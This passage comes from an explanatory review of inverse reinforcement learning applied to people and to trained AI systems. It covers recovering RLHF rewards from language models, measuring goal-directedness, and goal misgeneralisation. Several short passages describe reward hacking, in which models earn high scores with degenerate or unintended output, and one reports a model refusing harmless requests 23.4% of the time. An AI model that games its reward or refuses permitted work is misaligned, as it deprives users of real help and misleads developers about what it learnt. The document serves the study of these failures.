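An inferred reward can also be wrong because the demonstrator knew something that the observer doesn't. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of doctors choosing between two treatments. Treatment A is best for patients with low blood pressure, a quarter of the total, and treatment B is best for the rest. The doctors always choose correctly, but the records don't include blood pressure. An observer who uses standard IRL would conclude that B is better for everyone and that doctors make a mistake in 25% of cases. With a Boltzmann model and a temperature of 1, the observer would infer that B is worth 1.10 more than A. A program that acted on this reward would give B to every patient, including those who need A.

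The records fit both explanations equally well. Benac and colleagues choose to trust the doctors and ask how much information would have to be missing for the doctors' decisions to look sensible. Their method first infers a shared reward in the usual way and fixes it, then looks for the smallest adjustments to each patient's rewards that would make the recorded treatments look close to optimal. In the example, adding slightly more than 1.10 to the reward for A would be enough for each patient with low blood pressure. The other patients need no adjustment, so the average adjustment across all patients is about 0.27. The method can show which patients and situations the records fail to explain, but not that the missing information is blood pressure.

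The researchers checked this on simulated decisions, where they knew what was missing. In a simulation of cancer treatment, the average adjustment was 0.54 when they hid one unimportant measurement and 1.65 when they hid everything except the date. In a navigation task, it was 1.2 when one hidden fact determined which way to turn and 2.7 when two separate hidden facts each determined a turn.

They then applied the method to records of intensive care patients with low blood pressure, whose doctors could give fluids, a drug that raises blood pressure, both, or neither. Using all the recorded measurements, standard IRL matched 63% of the doctors' decisions, and the adjustments raised this to 89%. This increase is not strong evidence that information was missing, because the method can fit up to 120 adjustable numbers per patient to the same decisions it is trying to match, so it could also fit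 many decisions that were real mistakes by the doctors.

The sizes of the adjustments are more informative. The average was 13.7 when the researchers used only the time of each decision, and hardly changed when they added measurements that were poor predictors of treatment. It fell to 5.6 when they used all the measurements. Some of the remaining adjustment could reflect things that doctors noticed at the bedside but did not record, or mistakes or differences of opinion between doctors. An observer would need evidence from outside the records to distinguish these explanations.

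## Tests on trained AI systems

A trained AI system is easier to study than a person. An observer can ask it the same question thousands of times, change its environment and sometimes read its internal activity. The developers also know the reward function they used in training, so the observer can compare an inferred reward with it. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a 2016 paper, considers an experimenter who chooses the agent's environments to narrow down its possible rewards, which is much more practical with software than with people.

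Most recent work concerns language models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. Researchers testing IRL usually start from an existing reward model or classifier, so they know which reward they are trying to recover.

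### Recovering a toxicity reward

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) studied two small Pythia language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. The training reward was the output of a toxicity classifier, which gave less toxic text a higher score. To infer this reward, they paired toxic texts, representing the model before RLHF, with non-toxic texts, representing it afterwards. They then looked for a weighted sum of the model's internal features that scored the non-toxic text higher by a large margin.

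The paper reports that the inferred rewards classified sentences as toxic or non-toxic with 84.2% accuracy for the smaller model and 88.5% for the larger, and describes this as predicting human preferences. Its own error analysis gives lower figures. On 500 test sentences, half of them toxic, the smaller model's reward correctly classified 50% of the toxic sentences and 99.2% of the others, or 74.6% overall. The overall figure for the larger model was 84.6%.

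These figures compare the inferred reward with the sentences' labels. The larger model's inferred reward agreed with the training reward on 72.0% of the sentences. A failed reward from another run, which called every sentence non-toxic, agreed with it on 64.2%. The method's inferred reward therefore detected toxicity fairly well but matched the training reward much less closely.

The demonstrations were also idealised. The training pool contained 750 sentences labelled toxic and 750 labelled non-toxic, which apparently stood in for the model's outputs before and after a perfect RLHF run. A program can learn to detect toxicity from such sentences without learning anything about a particular language model. When the demonstrations came from an RLHF run that had hardly reduced toxicity, the method mostly failed.

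Joselowitz and colleagues also used the inferred rewards to train the original models again. The table shows the probability of toxic output on a standard set of prompts.

| Training | 70 million parameters | 410 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 12.4% | 23.7% |
| RLHF with the original reward | 6.7% | 22.2% |
| RLHF with a reward inferred from good demonstrations | 6.2% | 22.3% |
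| RLHF with a reward inferred from poor demonstrations | 16.5% | 23.6% |

The result for the smaller model is more informative, because the original reward hardly changed the larger model. But different rewards can lead to similar results. The method produced 60 reward functions over 60 passes through the data. Eight of the good ones classified sentences about equally well, although some mainly punished toxic text and others mainly rewarded harmless text. Joselowitz and colleagues see this as a strength, since users can pick the reward that suits them. That might help someone training a new model, but it doesn't help identify which reward shaped an existing one.

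### Measuring the remaining ambiguity

Several of the same researchers addressed this problem in a later paper. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, infer a probability distribution over reward functions. The reward is again a weighted sum of features, $R(o) = \theta \cdot \phi(o)$, where $o$ is a piece of text. For each prompt, they take an output $o^+$ from the trained model and an output $o^-$ from the untrained one, and assume that the probability of preferring $o^+$ is

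$$P(o^+ \succ o^-) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\bigl(-\alpha\,[R(o^+) - R(o^-)]\bigr)},$$

with a fixed $\alpha$. This is the Bradley–Terry model, a Boltzmann choice between two options. Starting from a Gaussian prior, they approximate the updated distribution with a separate Gaussian for each weight.

They measure ambiguity by the log-determinant of the covariance matrix. Because their approximation gives each weight a separate Gaussian, this is the sum of the logarithms of the weights' variances. With two weights of variance 1, the sum is 0. If the data reduce one variance to 0.25, it falls to −1.39, even though the other weight is as uncertain as before. A falling sum therefore doesn't show that every aspect of the reward is becoming clearer. The approximation can also hide ambiguity. If two features nearly always occur together, the data may determine only the sum of their weights, but separate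 Gaussians will make each weight look more certain than it is.

To reduce the ambiguity, Bou and colleagues divide the data into five rounds and use the result of each round as the prior for the next. For the language model Llama-3.2-1B, the log-determinant was −196 with a single round and −897 after five. If the reward uses all 2,048 of the model's internal features, the typical variance of a weight was about 29% lower after five rounds. Exact Bayesian updating gives the same answer whether the data arrive together or in parts, so the extra certainty must come from additional data or from the approximation.

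The accuracy on pairs was 76.0% with one round and 75.2% with five, so it did not show that the five-round reward was better, but retraining did show a difference between early and late rounds. With the reward from the first round, the language model learnt to write meaningless fragments that contained no toxic words. As in Schwarzer and colleagues' tests, training had led to outputs that the inferred reward wrongly scored highly. With rewards from later rounds, the model wrote fluent text, and its toxicity fell by about as much as with the true reward.

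Bou and colleagues also found that the reward's variance correlated almost perfectly (0.989) with how unusual a text was compared with the training data. This makes the variance a useful warning signal, but the correlation follows largely from the formula, because the variance of a weighted sum grows as the features move away from their average, whether or not the inferred weights are right.

### A behavioural model taken from the training objective

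A trained language model never compares the two outputs in a pair, so it may seem odd to treat them as a choice. The formula nevertheless follows from the usual objective of RLHF. Training maximises the expected reward minus a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for moving away from the original model $\pi_0$. The policy that does this best is

$$\pi_E(o \mid p) = \frac{1}{Z(p)}\,\pi_0(o \mid p)\,\exp\bigl(R(p,o)/\beta\bigr),$$

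where $p$ is the prompt and $Z(p)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose an observer sees one output from each model without knowing which is which. The odds that the first came from the trained model are then $\exp([R(p,o_1) - R(p,o_2)]/\beta)$, which is the Bradley–Terry formula with $\alpha = 1/\beta$.

Suppose a model gives a polite answer to some prompt 50% of the time before training and 90% afterwards. With $\beta = 0.1$, the reward for a polite answer must be higher than for an impolite one by 0.1 × log 9 ≈ 0.22. If the model had already been polite 90% of the time before training, the inferred difference would be zero. An ordinary Boltzmann model, which ignores the starting point, would infer a preference for politeness in both cases. The behaviour still only partially identifies the reward, because adding any amount that depends only on the prompt to the reward would produce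 the same behaviour.

The formula also assumes that training reached the optimum. If the developers stopped when the model was polite 70% of the time, the observer would infer a value of 0.085 instead of 0.22.

In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) use this behavioural model with a neural network as the reward function. The network learns to pick out the trained model's response from a set that also contains four responses from the original model. They tested the method on versions of Llama-2-7B trained with five known reward models. The rank correlation between the inferred and true rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, and the two rewards ordered pairs of responses the same way 84% to 88% of the time.

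Beigi and colleagues then trained the original model again using the inferred reward. In one comparison, the true reward was 2.15 before training, 4.55 after the original training and 4.41 after training on the inferred reward, so the inferred reward produced 94% of the original improvement. Imitating the trained model's responses produced 68%. These results are stronger evidence than the toxicity results for Pythia, because they compare the rewards directly and cover several reward models. The method took a lot of data, however, with the rank correlation rising from 0.79 with 5,000 pairs of responses to 0.89 with 50,000.

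Beigi and colleagues also broke the inferred reward down into features to look for reward hacking, where a model earns a high score without doing what its developers intended. Penalising the suspect features reduced one model's refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%. But they needed examples of the fault to identify such features, so the method is less useful for faults that nobody has noticed.

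### How well any reward explains a policy

IRL will return some reward function even for a system that isn't pursuing anything. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, therefore measure how much a reward function helps to predict a policy. They use the maximum causal entropy model, but let its inverse temperature $\beta$ take whatever value fits best:

$$\text{MEG}_R(\pi) = \max_\beta \; E_\pi\!\left[\sum_t \Bigl(\log \pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \tfrac{1}{|A|}\Bigr)\right].$$

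Here $\pi_\beta$ is the policy that the model predicts for reward $R$, and $|A|$ is the number of actions. MEG (maximum entropy goal-directedness) is zero if the reward predicts the actions no better than random guessing.

In their example, a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. The reward is 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best-fitting model also predicts 80%. The average logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's action is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. Predicting 50% for each direction gives −0.69, and MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because $\beta$ can be negative.

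If the reward is unknown, the observer searches a set of reward functions for the one with the highest score, which may not be the true reward. MacDermott and colleagues tested optimal agents in a small grid and enlarged the goal area. The score for the true reward fell because the goal had become easier to reach, so reaching it was weaker evidence that an agent was trying to. But the agents always went to the nearest goal squares, so a reward for those squares alone explained their behaviour better than the true reward did.

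The observer also has to decide what the reward may depend on. If it can depend on the actions themselves, every policy that always takes the same action in the same state gets the maximum score, because the observer can reward whatever the agent does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that scoring a language model on the text it writes wouldn't be very informative. It would be more informative to test whether a recommendation system acts as if it wants to change its users' tastes.

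### Language models as agents

When a language model acts in an environment, the observer can separate actions from outcomes, but can no longer take the behavioural model from the training objective. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied IRL to gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, in a grid where it had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. They assumed that the model gives each state a value and is more likely to move to neighbouring states with higher values. The inferred values predicted 45.2% of the model's moves in held-out data, but only 29.2% when it had to move without reasoning first. Random guessing among the four moves would be right 25% of the time.

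Okcu and colleagues also used the model's internal activity to estimate where it "believed" it was, then calculated how much value it lost by not taking the best action given that belief. The average loss fell from 0.47 before reasoning to 0.27 afterwards. The model may have become better at acting on that belief, but the inferred values predict fewer than half of its moves, so some of the loss could come from errors in those values. They acknowledge that their measurements don't identify the cause of each failure.

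In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave the same model grids containing a key but no door, so the key was useless. The model nearly always reached the goal, but it picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. An observer who assumes the model's beliefs are correct would infer a small reward for having keys, but the model might instead have acted as if keys are usually needed. Arghal and colleagues doubt that language models satisfy the assumptions under which experiments can identify an agent's goal, such as optimal behaviour and perfect generalisation.

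### Why the training reward may not predict new behaviour

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes an agent that received a reward in a video game only when it collected a coin. During training, the coin's position was strongly correlated with the end of the level, and the agent learnt to go to the end instead, which is called goal misgeneralisation. If the coin is always at the end, a reward for the coin and a reward for the end fit the training behaviour equally well. An observer who assumes that the agent wants what its developers rewarded will then wrongly predict what it does when the coin is somewhere else.

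The observer can run that test, but has to think of it first. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, derive limits on how precisely anyone can predict an agent in a new environment from behaviour alone, even if an internal model of the world guides the agent's actions.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, then trained some of them on a second object. They systematically tested each agent in mazes containing two objects, using 276 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first. The training reward did not specify which object to choose in most of these pairs. But when Brown and Young gave each object a score and assumed Boltzmann-rational choices, the scores correctly predicted the object chosen more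 often in 89.7% of held-out pairs.

The agents' choices therefore followed a consistent pattern, but the most recent training reward did not fully explain it. After training on the second object, agents still favoured features of the first. Shape also generally mattered more than colour, a known tendency of this kind of image-processing network. An observer who perfectly recovered the second reward would have missed both effects. Methods that compare a language model before and after RLHF have the same limitation, because they infer what the last stage of training changed and omit tendencies the model already had.

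Brown and Young also predicted the choices from the training history. They specified by hand the form of a model in which training raises the value of an object's features, then fitted its 57 parameters to agents whose training they knew. When fitted only to agents trained on one object, the model also predicted the choices of agents trained on two. It did better than a version that used only the last stage of training. This approach is possible because researchers can train hundreds of agents with known rewards.

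### Implications for inferring human preferences

Beigi and colleagues showed that an observer can recover much of a reward from behaviour as complicated as written text. But engineers chose the objective that links the reward to the text, so the observer started with a nearly correct behavioural model. Nobody has a comparable formula linking a person's rewards to their behaviour, so these experiments, like those with simulated biases, don't show which model to use for a real person.

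People also have no equivalent of the original language model. The closest parallel might be an employee's behaviour before and after their employer introduces a sales bonus. Comparing the two could show how much the employee values the bonus, but not why they took the job.

An IRL method that recovers an RLHF reward may not recover the preferences of the people who gave the feedback. If they chose longer answers because those answers looked more thorough, the reward model may have learnt to favour length. A perfect IRL method would then correctly infer a reward for length, even though the people wanted thoroughness.
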